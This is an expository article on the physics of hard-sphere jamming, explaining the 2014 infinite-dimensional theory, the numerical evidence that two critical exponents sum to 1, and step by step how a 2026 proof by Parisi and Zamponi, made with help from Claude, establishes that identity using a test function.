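# Why the 2026 proof about jamming by Parisi, Zamponi and Claude was simpler than expected

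## Jamming and the relation that had no proof

Jamming is the transition at which a disordered collection of particles becomes rigid as its density rises, while staying disordered. Grains and foams, for example, flow when there is room to move and hold their shape when there isn't. In 2014 five physicists (Patrick Charbonneau, Jorge Kurchan, Giorgio Parisi, Pierfrancesco Urbani and Francesco Zamponi) published a theory of this transition for an idealised material, hard spheres in a space of infinitely many dimensions. Two numbers in the theory, a and b, added up to 1 as precisely as anyone could compute them, but the five could not prove why. In June 2026 Parisi and Zamponi posted a proof, obtained by working with Claude, a large language model from Anthropic. The core of the proof is a short calculation with equations published in 2014.

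### Spheres in a box

In Physics World's *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam*, Zamponi illustrates jamming with a box of tennis balls floating without gravity or friction. A few balls bounce around like the molecules of a gas. As more balls are added, or the existing ones are inflated, each ball hits its neighbours sooner, until at some critical density the balls are wedged together and none can move. The packing fraction is the share of the box's volume that the balls occupy. Hard spheres can touch but not overlap, and they exert no force at a distance. Their equilibrium behaviour therefore depends only on the packing fraction, and temperature just sets how fast they move.

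Spheres can also lock up by crystallising. Given enough time, they settle into a repeating pattern, like oranges on a market stall. If they are compressed quickly, they freeze in disorder instead. Another way to avoid a crystal is to use spheres of slightly different diameters, as the Harvard physicist Ariel Amir mentions in a commentary on the 2014 work (Amir, in *Glasses, Jamming and Fractal Energy Landscapes*).

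Theorists can work out the properties of a crystal from small vibrations of its particles about their known positions. A jammed packing has no arrangement known in advance, because compressing the same liquid twice leaves the spheres in two different arrangements. Even the density at which they jam depends on how the liquid was compressed.

The spheres form a glass between the flowing liquid and the jammed packing. In a glass, each sphere rattles inside a cage of neighbours and, for practical purposes, never gets out. Further squeezing shrinks the cages and raises the pressure, which becomes infinite at jamming, where the spheres press directly on one another. Zamponi (2015) concluded in his lecture slides, *Critical exponents at jamming*, that a theory of jamming first needs a theory of glass.

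### Three exponents

Near a transition, many quantities vanish or grow without limit as some power of the distance from it, and that power is called a critical exponent. If a quantity grows as x^(−1/2) while x shrinks to zero, cutting x to a quarter doubles it, however small x already is. Physicists care about exponents because systems that differ in almost every other respect tend to share them. Jamming is a rather extreme case, since the jamming density depends on the history of the packing but the exponents apparently do not. In a later review, *Glass and Jamming Transitions*, the same five physicists (Charbonneau, Kurchan and colleagues, 2016) noted that two very different ways of sampling jammed packings led to the same exponents, and conjectured that every jammed state shares them.

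Three of these exponents describe things that one could measure in a packing.

The first, α, concerns small gaps. If two spheres of diameter D have their centres a distance r apart, the gap between their surfaces is r − D. The pair correlation function g(r) compares how often two spheres lie at distance r with how often they would if scattered at random. In a jammed packing, many pairs touch and many more nearly touch. Just beyond contact, g(r) ~ (r − D)^(−α), with α about 0.41, so halving the gap raises g by about a third.

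Spheres in contact push on each other with different strengths, and the exponent θ describes how the weakest forces are distributed. If P(f) is the probability density of a contact having force f, then P(f) ~ f^θ for small f, with θ about 0.42. Very weak contacts are therefore rare, and P(f) falls to zero as f does.

The last exponent, κ, describes how much the spheres still rattle just short of jamming. The mean square of the distance they move within their cages, Δ, shrinks as the pressure p grows, following Δ ~ p^(−κ). If each sphere rattled independently in a cage of fixed neighbours, κ would be 2, and a tenfold rise in pressure would shrink Δ by a factor of 100. The theory gives a κ of about 1.42, which means Δ shrinks by a factor of only about 26. The spheres therefore keep far more freedom to move than they could have independently. Charbonneau, Kurchan and colleagues (2014) took this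 as support for the view that the spheres move cooperatively, in *Fractal free energy landscapes in structural glasses*, a short account of the theory for non-specialists.

Ordinary solids such as crystals and normal glasses should not show power laws for small gaps or weak forces, so a theory of jamming has to explain why these laws arise as well as what their exponents are.

### Why infinitely many dimensions

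Physicists who can't solve a problem exactly usually start from a similar problem that they can solve exactly, then add small corrections. For a thin gas, they start from a gas whose particles don't interact, and for a crystal, they start from a perfect lattice. Charbonneau and colleagues explain in the 2016 review that neither approach works for a glass, because there is no small quantity to expand in. The particles interact too strongly for the gas approach, and the lattice approach requires knowing their resting positions in advance, which nobody does for a glass.

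Theorists get around this by treating the number of dimensions, d, as a variable. A sphere in d dimensions is the set of points within a fixed distance of a centre, where each point has d coordinates, so the definition works for any d. In a dense liquid, the number of neighbours around each sphere grows exponentially with d, and with that many neighbours, chance differences among them average out. In the limit of infinite d, the problem of many interacting particles reduces to that of a single effective particle under a random force whose statistics must be consistent with the motion it produces. Theorists can derive exact equations for this limit, and 1/d then serves as the missing small quantity.

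Similar expansions had already been used in atomic physics and in the theory of strongly interacting electrons, and Kirkpatrick, Thirumalai and Wolynes proposed one for glasses in the late 1980s. But the tools for solving the infinite-dimensional problem were not yet ready, and members of the later group of five began working directly on hard spheres only around 2006.

A solution in infinitely many dimensions reveals little about ordered packings in any particular dimension. Eight and twenty-four dimensions, for instance, each have an exceptionally dense lattice that the limit as d goes to infinity does not predict. Disordered packings, such as tennis balls poured into a box, depend much less on the dimension. Simulations in two to twelve dimensions give a gap exponent that agrees with the infinite-dimensional value, although nobody has derived this agreement from the theory.

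### Basins within basins

Exact equations still need a solution, and the solution for hard spheres near jamming has a peculiar structure that goes by the name of full replica symmetry breaking. Parisi discovered this structure decades earlier in a model of spin glasses, which are disordered magnetic materials. Physics Today's *Parisi shares Nobel Prize for breakthroughs in understanding disordered systems* counts hard-sphere jamming among the problems on which that discovery later helped. (Parisi received half of the 2021 physics prize.)

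A replica is an imagined copy of the system that obeys the same rules as every other copy. The theorist asks how far apart two replicas typically are, measured by how much the positions of their spheres differ. In a simple glass, one distance describes every pair of replicas in the same glassy state. These replicas are symmetric, meaning that exchanging any two of them changes nothing. Near jamming, some pairs are closer together than others, and the replicas form clusters within larger clusters, which breaks the symmetry. The symmetry is fully broken when this nesting continues without end, and the theory then needs a whole function to describe the distances instead of a single number.

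The nesting means that at least two of the three distances between any three states must be equal, just as two sisters in a family tree are equally distant from their cousin.

Charbonneau and colleagues describe the same idea as a landscape with water in it. When the water is high, a boat can go anywhere, which corresponds to the liquid. As the water falls, it separates into lakes with mountains between them, and each lake is a different glass. The classical picture has only these lakes. In the 2014 theory, the bed of each lake is also rough, so when the water gets low enough the lake breaks up into ponds, with smaller ponds inside them. This breakup begins at the Gardner transition, named after Elizabeth Gardner, who found it in spin-glass models in the 1980s.

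They also looked for signs of it by computer. They took one glass at a chosen starting pressure, compressed it in several independent runs until it was very nearly jammed, and compared which pairs of spheres were in contact at the end of each run. If a glass were a single smooth lake, the contacts should be settled as soon as the liquid had frozen, and all the runs should agree. If the lake breaks up into ponds, the runs should agree more when they start at a higher pressure. The agreement did rise smoothly with the starting pressure. The test is qualitative and could hardly show that the nesting is infinite, but its result is hard to reconcile with a single smooth lake.

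The simple picture also gets the exponents wrong. In *Exact theory of dense amorphous hard spheres in high dimension III*, the paper that contains the theory, Charbonneau, Kurchan and colleagues (2013) pointed out that a calculation with only one level of clusters gives κ = 1 and misses the power laws for gaps and forces. A calculation with infinitely many levels gives all three exponents.

A property called marginal stability makes the difference. A marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back when someone nudges it. But if the bowl's curvature is zero in one direction, nothing pushes the marble back after a small nudge that way, so it sits at the edge of instability. At many phase transitions this happens only at a single point, and the system is stable on either side. Beyond the Gardner transition, it happens throughout the phase. Charbonneau and colleagues showed in the technical paper that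 one curvature of the solution (an eigenvalue of the matrix of its second derivatives) is zero everywhere in that phase. Since hard spheres always reach jamming from inside the phase, the jammed state is marginally stable too.

The full name is phase-space marginal stability, because the "bowl" belongs to the statistical description of all the arrangements the spheres could take. It is different from a physical packing being about to collapse. The equations near jamming have a family of candidate solutions, one for each value of a parameter c, and marginal stability determines which one is correct.

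### What was missing in 2014

Close to jamming, the equations simplify and contain three exponents, a, b and c. Short formulas convert these into the measurable exponents (for example, κ = 1 + c and α = a/b). The three are not independent. The five physicists derived one relation by hand, b = (1 + c)/2, which is the only choice of b that leaves a non-trivial equation to solve.

They had no such argument for a, so they had to find its value by solving the equations numerically. The result agreed with 1 − b to within their numerical error. If a + b = 1 holds exactly, then a = (1 − c)/2, and c alone fixes all the exponents of the transition. In the paper's conclusions, they called a + b = 1 "a relation that we were not able to prove".

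The lack of a proof mattered because a separate theory by Matthieu Wyart and collaborators, which starts from the mechanical stability of the contacts in a packing, implied the same relation. A proof would show that two different starting points lead to exactly the same exponents. Until then, there was only strong numerical evidence that they did.

The technical paper went online as a preprint in October 2013 and appeared in the *Journal of Statistical Mechanics* in 2014, so people usually date it to 2014. Parisi and Zamponi posted the proof as a preprint in June 2026, and the same journal published it on 1 July 2026 (issue 7, article 073301). Live Science's *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI to solve decades-old math* slightly overstates how long the puzzle had been open, which was less than thirteen years.

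Parisi and Zamponi proved one identity within an existing theory of jamming. They did not solve jamming as a whole, though the headlines might give that impression. The proof did not require any change to the theory, gives no new value for any exponent, and does not explain why packings in three dimensions behave so much like packings in infinitely many. It shows that the identity, previously a very reliable numerical fact about the 2014 equations, follows from those equations.

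One of the equations near jamming is linear in an unknown function and contains a, b and c. The proof multiplies that equation by a freely chosen function, called a test function, and integrates over the whole line. For most choices, the resulting integrals are too complicated to be useful. For one well-chosen test function, two groups of awkward terms cancel, and a few simple integrals remain. Marginal stability implies that two of these balance each other exactly, which leaves b − a − c multiplied by an integral, and this product must be zero. The integral is not zero, which takes some extra work to show, so a = b − c. Substituting b = (1 + c)/2 then gives a + b = 1.

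## The numerical evidence: equations and computed values

Charbonneau and colleagues found a, b and c in 2014 by solving two differential equations and one integral condition on a computer. Neither the equations nor the condition gives an obvious reason why a and b should add up to 1.

### Heights and widths

In the theory, a variable y labels the levels of clusters within clusters, from the largest clusters at small y to the innermost ones at large y. At jamming, y runs from 1 to infinity. A second variable, h, is the gap between two spheres, rescaled so that it stays finite in infinitely many dimensions. The spheres are apart when h is positive. Negative h would mean that they overlap, which hard spheres cannot do, but the equations still extend to negative values of h, and the solution there gives the distribution of contact forces. For each y, the function P(y, h) is essentially a probability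 density for h.

The exponents a, b and c come from the shape of P at large y. For negative h, P has a peak of height y^c and width y^(−c). For positive h, it stays finite. These two regions are separated by a narrow strip around h = 0, of width y^(−b), in which P has height y^a. The function p₁(t) is the shape of P inside the strip, where t is the gap h measured in units of the strip's width (h times y^b, up to a constant).

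The shape of the peak on the negative side depends on details such as the density, and a scaling argument can't determine it. But the equations for the strip don't contain the density, so the theory gives the same exponents for packings that jam at different densities.

The formulas for α and θ follow from joining the strip to the regions on either side. The right-hand tail of p₁ gives the law for small gaps. Suppose it falls off as t^(−α). In terms of h, this is y^a (h y^b)^(−α), which has to join a function that doesn't depend on y. The powers of y must therefore cancel, so a = αb, or α = a/b. The left-hand tail, which gives the law for weak forces, grows as |t|^θ and has to join the peak. So y^a |h y^b|^θ must match y^c |h y^c|^θ, which means a + bθ = c + cθ, or θ = (c − a)/(b − c).

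The formula κ = 1 + c comes instead from the mean square distance between replicas, which shrinks as y^(−1−c). Just short of jamming, at a finite pressure p, the hierarchy stops at a y proportional to p, so the size of the innermost cages shrinks as p^(−1−c).

The five physicists did derive the relation b = (1 + c)/2 in 2014, and it too has a short derivation. As y changes, P spreads out by diffusion and also drifts. In a strip of width y^(−b), diffusion acts at a rate of y^(2b−c−2) and drift at a rate of y^(−1). If the exponents differ, one process dominates at large y. Both matter only if 2b − c − 2 = −1, which rearranges to b = (1 + c)/2.

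### The equation for J

Hard spheres put a sharp edge into the theory at h = 0. In the equations it appears as the step function s(t), which is 1 for negative t and 0 for positive t. The function J(t) is the correction to that edge inside the strip, and it solves

(c/2) J″ = (−b + cs) t J′ + J − s + (c²/4)(J′)²

with J = 1 on the far left and J = 0 on the far right. The last term contains the square of J′, which makes the equation non-linear. Since b depends on c, the only free parameter is c.

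If someone knows J and its slope at one point, a computer can follow the equation step by step and draw the rest of the curve. Here, though, the two known values of J are at opposite ends of the line. Charbonneau and colleagues used a shooting method, which gets round this by trial and error: guess the missing starting value, integrate to the other end, see by how much the curve misses its target there, and correct the guess. They reported a unique solution for each c. (The equation does have others, which the proof has to exclude.)

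One combination of s and J turns out to matter more than J itself:

f = s + (c/2) J″

In 2014 this combination appeared only written out in full. Parisi and Zamponi (2026) named it f in *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming*. Like the step function, f is 1 on the far left and 0 on the far right, but it has no jump, because s drops by 1 and J″ rises by 2/c at t = 0, and the two changes cancel in f.

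f also settles to its end values very fast. The correction J dies out on the right roughly as exp(−bt²/c), and with the values of b and c given below, this factor is under a millionth by t = 3. On the left the decay is slower, and the corresponding factor gets that small at about t = −4.5. The whole transition from 1 to 0 therefore takes place within a few units of t, and any integral that contains f(1 − f) or f′ gets almost all of its value from there.

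### The equation for p₁, which fixes a

The second equation is linear in p₁:

(c/2) p₁″ = (a − cs) p₁ + (b − cs) t p₁′ − (c²/2)(p₁′J′ + p₁J″)

Once c is chosen and J is known, a is the only unknown number in it. The behaviour of p₁ at the two ends determines a.

Far from t = 0, J′ and J″ vanish, and the equation has two kinds of solution on each side. One is a power law, with the exponents α and θ found by matching. The other blows up, growing as exp(bt²/c) on the right, so it can't join the rest of P. So p₁ has to be a pure power law at both ends.

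Integrating from the power law at the far left to t = 0 gives a curve with a certain ratio of slope to height at that point. Integrating from the far right gives a curve with another ratio. Rescaling either curve can make the heights agree, but it doesn't change the ratios, so for most values of a the two curves meet at a kink. Only special values of a give a smooth p₁. Similarly, a guitar string can vibrate only at certain pitches because it's fixed at both ends.

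p₁ must also be positive everywhere, because it comes from a probability. Only one of the special values meets this requirement, so each c gives a definite value of a.

Charbonneau and colleagues used bisection to find the right value of a. They started with a range that contained it and repeatedly halved the range, each time keeping the half that contained the value. If the range has width 1, seventeen halvings are enough for five decimals.

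### The integral that fixes c

So far c could be anything between 0 and 1. What fixes it is marginal stability.

Charbonneau and colleagues wrote the condition that one eigenvalue is zero as an integral over h that must equal 1. They showed that when the clusters are nested without end, the integral equals 1 for every y. This isn't true when there are only finitely many levels of nesting.

At large y, the integral gets its value from the peak on the negative side, because the strip is too narrow to contribute. It therefore gives no information about p₁. (It does give the number of contacts: each sphere touches 2d others on average in d dimensions, which is just enough to make a packing rigid.) But if a quantity equals 1 for every y, its derivative with respect to y is zero, and this is a second condition. In the second condition only the strip contributes. Written with f, it involves two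 integrals over all t:

N = ∫ p₁ f² (1 − f) dt

D = ∫ p₁ (f′)² dt

The condition then takes the form y = ½ y^(2b−c) D/N. Because b = (1 + c)/2, the power 2b − c is exactly 1, and y cancels. What remains is

N/D = 1/2

D is large when f falls steeply from 1 to 0, and N is large when f stays at intermediate values over a long range of t. The condition, in which p₁ is the weight, requires N/D to equal one half, and most values of c don't satisfy it. The computer tries a value of c, solves for J, then for a and p₁, computes N/D, and adjusts c until the ratio is one half.

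### The values

Charbonneau and colleagues arrived at the following numbers.

| Exponent | Where it comes from | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | the tails of p₁ | 0.29213 |
| b | (1 + c)/2 | 0.70787 |
| c | N/D = 1/2 | 0.41574 |
| α (small gaps) | a/b | 0.41269 |
| θ (weak forces) | (c − a)/(b − c) | 0.42311 |
| κ (residual motion) | 1 + c | 1.41574 |

The sum is correct, since 0.29213 + 0.70787 = 1.00000, and so is the conversion to α, since 0.29213/0.70787 = 0.41269. The formula for θ gives 0.12361/0.29213 = 0.42313, which is off by 2 in the last digit because the inputs are rounded. For example, if c is 0.415736, then θ is 0.42311.

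The division for θ shows the identity in its other form, a = b − c: the denominator is 0.29213, which is a again.

The relation a + b = 1 also appears in the physical exponents. In the 2016 review, Charbonneau and colleagues describe the nested clusters as a fractal with dimension 2/κ. This equals 1.41269, which matches 1 + α to every digit. The definitions don't require the two to agree. Since α = a/b, 1 + α is (a + b)/b, while 2/κ is 1/b, so they are equal only if a + b = 1.

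The arithmetic is one of two possible sources of error in these numbers. A computer has to cut off the infinite line and divide the rest into small steps, and the answer depends slightly on how it does both. Charbonneau and colleagues put the resulting error at less than 1 in the last digit, which they called a conservative estimate.

The other is that the equations for the strip might not be the right limit of the full theory, because their derivation begins with a guess about how P behaves at large y. To test the guess, Charbonneau and colleagues solved the full equations separately, at one density, with 100 levels of clusters and y going up to 10,000. The quantities that should shrink as powers of y did so, and in the strip the curves approached the J and p₁ computed from the two equations above. I think this is good evidence that the strip equations are the right limit, though it doesn't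 determine a + b any more precisely.

### Why the sum is surprising

The equation for p₁ does not by itself make a + b equal 1 for every c, so rearranging its terms is not enough to prove the relation. Before tackling the full problem, Charbonneau and colleagues studied a toy model in which J is zero everywhere. The equation for p₁ is then much simpler, but its tails still fix a for each c. At c = 0.4, they found a = 0.29110, and b is 0.7, so the sum is 0.99110. At c = 0.5, a is 0.38923 and b is 0.75, so the sum is 1.13923.

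The full equations behave similarly but give slightly smaller values of a. At c = 0.41574, for example, an approximate formula for the toy model gives a ≈ 0.305, compared with 0.292 in the full theory.

As c increases, the a that comes from the tails of p₁ rises, while the a that the identity requires, (1 − c)/2, falls. The two can easily cross, so it's no surprise that a + b equals 1 for some c, but it is strange that the integral condition, which looks unrelated, gives exactly that c.

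Parisi and Zamponi similarly note in their paper that the relation is compatible with both conditions but can't be seen in either. The condition on a concerns only how p₁ behaves at the two ends. The condition on c is a ratio of integrals over the region in the middle, and a doesn't appear in it explicitly. Both conditions depend on J, for which nobody has a formula. Charbonneau and colleagues remarked that even in the toy model a isn't a simple rational function of c, because the condition that determines a is too complicated. With so little visible structure, one would expect a + b to be a messy number.

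### What the digits are worth

Five decimals are enough to rule out a wrong guess. For example, κ = 1.41574 is close to the square root of 2 (1.41421), but they differ in the third decimal, and the numerical error is far too small to explain the difference. The guess a + b = 1 passed the same kind of test.

Wyart's mechanical theory had already predicted this relation, in the form α = 1/(2 + θ), and the computed values satisfy it to five decimals. Coincidence is therefore a much less likely explanation than it would be if someone had spotted the pattern afterwards. Given six numbers and some freedom in how to combine them, people will sooner or later find a combination close to a whole number.

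So by 2014 there was little doubt that the identity was true. More digits would have made it slightly more certain, and in 2026 Parisi and Zamponi had Claude write a new program for a high-precision check before they asked for a proof. But no number of digits could rule out a discrepancy in later ones, and a computed sum of 1.00000 does not explain why the two conditions together should produce that result. Physics World describes the problem as well suited to a machine because the conjecture was clear, the numerical answer was known, and only the analytical proof was missing.

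The numerical work produced another clue, which went unpublished at the time. The linear equation also has solutions that change sign. They have power-law tails too, but each corresponds to a different value of a. They have no physical meaning, because a probability can't be negative. Parisi and Zamponi mention in the 2026 paper that they had tried a p₁ with one sign change anyway, and that the identity still held.

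They don't give the values they found, so it's hard to say how precise this check was. Still, it makes a coincidence less plausible, because it would have had to happen twice. If a + b = 1 holds even when p₁ is no longer a probability, the reason probably lies in the form of the equations, and an argument that uses only their algebra might be enough to explain it.

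## The core of the proof: one test function and two cancellations

Parisi and Zamponi find the value of a from the form of the equations alone, without finding p₁. They do this with a test function, a standard way to learn something about an equation that nobody can solve.

### The method on a small example

Suppose p(x) is a function that dies off quickly in both directions and satisfies

p″ + (xp)′ + λp = 0

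for some unknown number λ. As with a in the equation for p₁, only special values of λ allow a well-behaved solution. Mathematicians call these values eigenvalues. One way to find them is to solve for p. A quicker way is to multiply every term by x and integrate over the whole line.

Integration by parts moves a derivative from one factor in an integral to the other, at the cost of a minus sign and a boundary term. The boundary terms are zero here because p vanishes at both ends. In the first term, integration by parts turns ∫xp″ into −∫p′, which is zero for the same reason. In the second, it turns ∫x(xp)′ into −∫xp. The third term is just λ∫xp. Adding them up gives

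(λ − 1) ∫ xp dx = 0

so λ = 1, unless the integral is zero. Nobody had to find p.

The integral ∫xp can be zero, though. One solution is p = x e^(−x²/2), which has λ = 1 and a positive integral. But p = e^(−x²/2) is also a solution, with λ = 0. It is symmetric about x = 0, so the two halves of the integral cancel and the formula becomes 0 = 0. λ can be any whole number from 0 upwards, and the integral is zero for all of them except 1. To conclude that λ = 1, we need a separate reason to believe that the integral isn't zero.

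The choice of x matters too. Multiplying by x³ instead gives

6 ∫ xp dx + (λ − 3) ∫ x³p dx = 0

This equation is also true, but it contains two unknown integrals, so it doesn't determine λ. It becomes useful only if some other fact about p relates the integrals. For example, if ∫x³p is three times ∫xp, the equation becomes 3(λ − 1)∫xp = 0, so λ is again 1 unless ∫xp is zero.

The proof about jamming resembles the x³ version. Its test function leaves three integrals, K, N and D, and the extra fact is a relation between N and D that follows from marginal stability.

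### An equation for f

The test function in the proof is built from f, so the first job is to find out which equation f obeys. The equation for J was

(c/2) J″ = (−b + cs) t J′ + J − s + (c²/4)(J′)²

Moving s to the left turns the left side into s + (c/2)J″, which is f:

f = (−b + cs) t J′ + J + (c²/4)(J′)²

Now differentiate twice. On either side of t = 0 the step function s is constant, so its derivative is zero there. The first derivative is

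f′ = (−b + cs)(J′ + tJ″) + J′ + (c²/2) J′J″

and the second, multiplied by c/2 for convenience, is

(c/2) f″ = (c/2)(−b + cs)(2J″ + tJ‴) + (c/2) J″ + (c³/4)[(J″)² + J′J‴]

This looks worse than the equation it came from. But the definition of f says that (c/2)J″ = f − s, and differentiating that gives (c/2)J‴ = f′. Putting these in removes every J″ and J‴:

(c/2) f″ = (1 − 2b + 2cs)(f − s) + c(f − s)² + (c²/2) J′f′ − (b − cs) t f′

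The relation b = (1 + c)/2 makes 1 − 2b equal to −c. The first two terms then have a common factor, and together they are

c (f − s)(f + s − 1)

On the right, where s = 0, this is cf(f − 1). On the left, where s = 1, it is c(f − 1)f. The two are the same, so s drops out of this part of the equation. (Multiplying out the brackets and using s² = s, which holds for any number that is either 0 or 1, gives the same result.) With any other value of b, an extra multiple of f − s would remain. What results is

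(c/2) f″ = −c f(1 − f) + (c²/2) J′f′ − (b − cs) t f′

J now appears in only one place, as a factor J′ in front of f′.

### Moving the derivatives off p₁

The second equation, the linear one for p₁, was

(c/2) p₁″ = (a − cs) p₁ + (b − cs) t p₁′ − (c²/2)(p₁′J′ + p₁J″)

The last bracket is the derivative of the product p₁J′, which makes it easy to integrate by parts. Multiply the whole equation by a test function ξ(t), integrate over all t, and move every derivative off p₁:

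- ∫ξp₁″ becomes ∫p₁ξ″, after two integrations by parts.
- ∫ξ(b − cs)tp₁′ becomes −∫p₁(b − cs)(ξ + tξ′), because the derivative now acts on the product tξ.
- ∫ξ(p₁J′)′ becomes −∫p₁J′ξ′.

Collecting everything on one side, the coefficient of ξ itself is −(a − cs) + (b − cs). The two cs terms cancel and leave b − a. So

∫ p₁ [ (c/2) ξ″ + (b − cs) t ξ′ − (c²/2) J′ξ′ + (b − a) ξ ] dt = 0

for every test function that dies out fast enough at both ends. There are no derivatives of p₁ left in this formula. It is just a weight in an integral, and all the derivatives are on ξ, which one is free to choose.

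Most choices are useless. Take a bell curve, ξ = e^(−t²/2). The formula then becomes

(½ − a) ∫ p₁ξ dt − ½ ∫ t²p₁ξ dt + c ∫ s t²p₁ξ dt + (c²/2) ∫ t J′p₁ξ dt = 0

This statement about a is correct, but it contains four integrals that nobody can evaluate without solving for p₁, and one of them also requires J′. The same problem arose with x³ in the small example, where an extra fact resolved it, but here no other condition in the theory connects the integrals.

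### The ends of the line and the jump in the middle

Integrating by parts requires the boundary terms to vanish, and p₁ doesn't decay at the ends as p did in the small example. On the left p₁ grows as |t|^θ, but 1 − f decays there like a Gaussian, much faster than any power law grows, so a factor of 1 − f in ξ makes the boundary term vanish. On the right f itself decays like a Gaussian, so a factor of f is enough.

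This step uses the condition that selects a. For a wrong value of a, p₁ would blow up at one or both ends about as fast as the test function decays, so the boundary terms might not vanish. Integration by parts also connects this condition on the ends of p₁ with the integral condition on the middle, because it relates a function's behaviour at the ends of an interval to integrals over the inside.

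That leaves the jump of s at t = 0. One can split every integral at t = 0 and integrate each half by parts. This adds boundary terms at t = 0, which need to cancel between the halves. The term that contains s also contains a factor t, so it is zero at t = 0. The others contain only p₁, ξ, J′ and the first derivatives of p₁ and ξ, so they cancel if all of these are continuous there.

J′ doesn't jump, since only J″ does. In the equation for p₁, the jumps of s and J″ enter in the combination s + (c/2)J″, which is f again and is continuous. So p₁ is smooth enough. For a ξ made from f, the remaining question is whether f′ jumps. The formula for f′ above, evaluated just to the right and just to the left of zero, gives a difference of

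−cJ′(0) + (c²/2) J′(0) × (2/c) = 0

where 2/c is the jump of J″. Even f″ is continuous, since the only term in its equation that contains s has a factor t. The sharp edge that hard spheres put into the theory therefore has no effect on the calculation.

### The choice ξ = f(1 − f)

Now take f(1 − f) as the test function. It is zero at both ends and positive where f lies between 0 and 1. Its derivatives are

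ξ′ = (1 − 2f) f′

ξ″ = (1 − 2f) f″ − 2(f′)²

The formula needs (c/2)ξ″, and the equation for f says what (c/2)f″ is. Substituting it gives

(c/2) ξ″ = (1 − 2f)[ −c f(1 − f) + (c²/2) J′f′ − (b − cs) t f′ ] − c(f′)²

With the three other terms of the formula, there are now seven terms under the integral. Two contain J′f′. One comes from (c/2)ξ″ and is

+(c²/2)(1 − 2f) J′f′

The other was in the formula already, as −(c²/2)J′ξ′, and with ξ′ written out it is

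−(c²/2)(1 − 2f) J′f′

They cancel. This is the important cancellation, because it removes the only remaining trace of J apart from f.

Two more terms contain tf′. The one from (c/2)ξ″ is −(b − cs)(1 − 2f)tf′, and the one already in the formula, (b − cs)tξ′, equals +(b − cs)(1 − 2f)tf′. They cancel too, which removes the last s from the formula.

Three of the seven terms are left:

−c(1 − 2f) f(1 − f) − c(f′)² + (b − a) f(1 − f)

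Multiplying out the first and collecting the multiples of f(1 − f) gives

∫ p₁ [ (b − a − c) f(1 − f) + 2c f²(1 − f) − c(f′)² ] dt = 0

Each term is a constant times one of three integrals. N = ∫p₁f²(1 − f) dt and D = ∫p₁(f′)² dt are the two from the condition that fixes c. The third is new:

K = ∫ p₁ f(1 − f) dt

In these terms the equation reads (b − a − c)K + 2cN − cD = 0. Since b = (1 + c)/2, b − c is the same as 1 − b, and so

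c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K

This identity is the heart of the proof. Marginal stability, in the form that the 2014 paper had already derived, says that N/D = 1/2, or D = 2N. The left side is then zero, which leaves

(1 − a − b)K = 0

Either a + b = 1 or K = 0. As in the small example, completing the argument requires showing that the remaining integral isn't zero, and for that Parisi and Zamponi need a separate argument about the sign of f.

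### What happens away from the right c

The identity c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K doesn't depend on marginal stability, which came in only at the last step. It holds for every c between 0 and 1, with the a that belongs to that c. Dividing by K gives

1 − a − b = c(D − 2N)/K

So whenever c has the wrong value, a + b differs from 1 by an amount proportional to how much the stability condition fails.

This explains the strange numerical results. As long as K isn't zero, a + b = 1 and D = 2N are equivalent, so a + b must equal 1 at exactly the value of c that the integral condition determines.

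One could therefore have found c in 2014 without computing N or D, by solving for a at several values of c and looking for the one where a = (1 − c)/2. This would still have been a numerical search. As Parisi and Zamponi point out, the relation gives a once c is known but doesn't determine c, and there is still no formula for 0.41574.

The calculation doesn't assume that p₁ is positive either. It uses only the linear equation and the power-law tails, so it also applies to solutions that change sign, each with its own eigenvalue a and its own K, N and D. This explains the unpublished observation that the relation also held for a p₁ with one node (one change of sign). If c makes D = 2N with this p₁ as the weight, then (1 − a − b)K = 0 again, so a + b = 1 unless K = 0.

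If p₁ changes sign, K might be zero, because the positive and negative parts of the integral could cancel. Parisi and Zamponi think K is probably non-zero for these solutions in general, but they don't prove it. The small example gives some reason for caution, because the corresponding integral there was zero for every eigenvalue but one. Still, the numerical result with one node is what one would expect from the calculation above alone if K isn't zero.

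### Why the terms cancel

The two cancellations look like luck when they first appear. They aren't. Move the two terms with f′ in the equation for f to the left side:

(c/2) f″ + (b − cs) t f′ − (c²/2) J′f′ = −c f(1 − f)

The first three terms in the bracket of the test-function formula have these same coefficients, with ξ in place of f. The match comes from the full equations of the 2014 theory, before one zooms in on the strip around h = 0. In those equations, the probability P drifts at a rate that depends on y and h, and the same rate appears in the equation for the quantity that becomes f in the strip.

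It follows that the J′f′ terms and the tf′ terms cancel for any function of f, and not just for f(1 − f). If ξ = G(f) for some function G, the chain rule and the equation for f give

∫ p₁ [ (b − a) G − c f(1 − f) G′ + (c/2) G″ (f′)² ] dt = 0

where the primes on G mean derivatives with respect to f. J has gone in every case. What distinguishes f(1 − f) is which integrals remain.

The simplest candidate, G = f, fails at once. On the far left f is 1 and p₁ grows, so ∫p₁f is infinite. To keep the integrals finite, G has to vanish both at f = 1 and at f = 0. (The right end needs this too, because p₁ falls off only as t^(−0.41), too slowly for its integral to converge.)

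G = f²(1 − f) passes this test and already appears in N, but its second derivative, 2 − 6f, isn't constant. Besides N and D, the formula then contains two new integrals, ∫p₁f(f′)² and ∫p₁f³(1 − f), which marginal stability doesn't constrain.

G″ must be constant to produce D and no other integral of that type, so G is quadratic. The only quadratics that vanish at 0 and at 1 are multiples of f(1 − f), so this is the only suitable function of f, up to a constant factor.

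### In what sense this is simple

A physics undergraduate can do every step above, since the steps only involve differentiating a product, applying the chain rule, integrating by parts, and substituting one equation into another. In the published paper, the test-function formula and the resulting theorem take up about a page, and the equation for f and its behaviour at t = 0 take up roughly another half page. The proof uses no new physical idea and consists of algebra with equations that were in print by 2014.

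The proof also avoids the parts of the problem that looked hard. It works without knowing J or p₁, evaluating any of the three integrals, or finding a formula that connects J to p₁ at each t. One relation between the three integrals, all weighted by p₁, is enough.

Checking the proof is much easier than finding it, though. The argument that singles out f(1 − f) is hindsight. It starts from the equation for f, and one has to have a reason to derive that equation in the first place. Charbonneau and colleagues took J as their unknown. Someone who wrote the test function in terms of J would have

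ξ = [s + (c/2)J″][1 − s − (c/2)J″]

whose second derivative contains the fourth derivative of J. Nothing about this expression suggests that it will simplify the equation for p₁. There were hints, such as the factor 1 − f in N and the (f′)² in D, which is what the second derivative of a function of f produces. But they are hints only to someone who already has test functions in mind.

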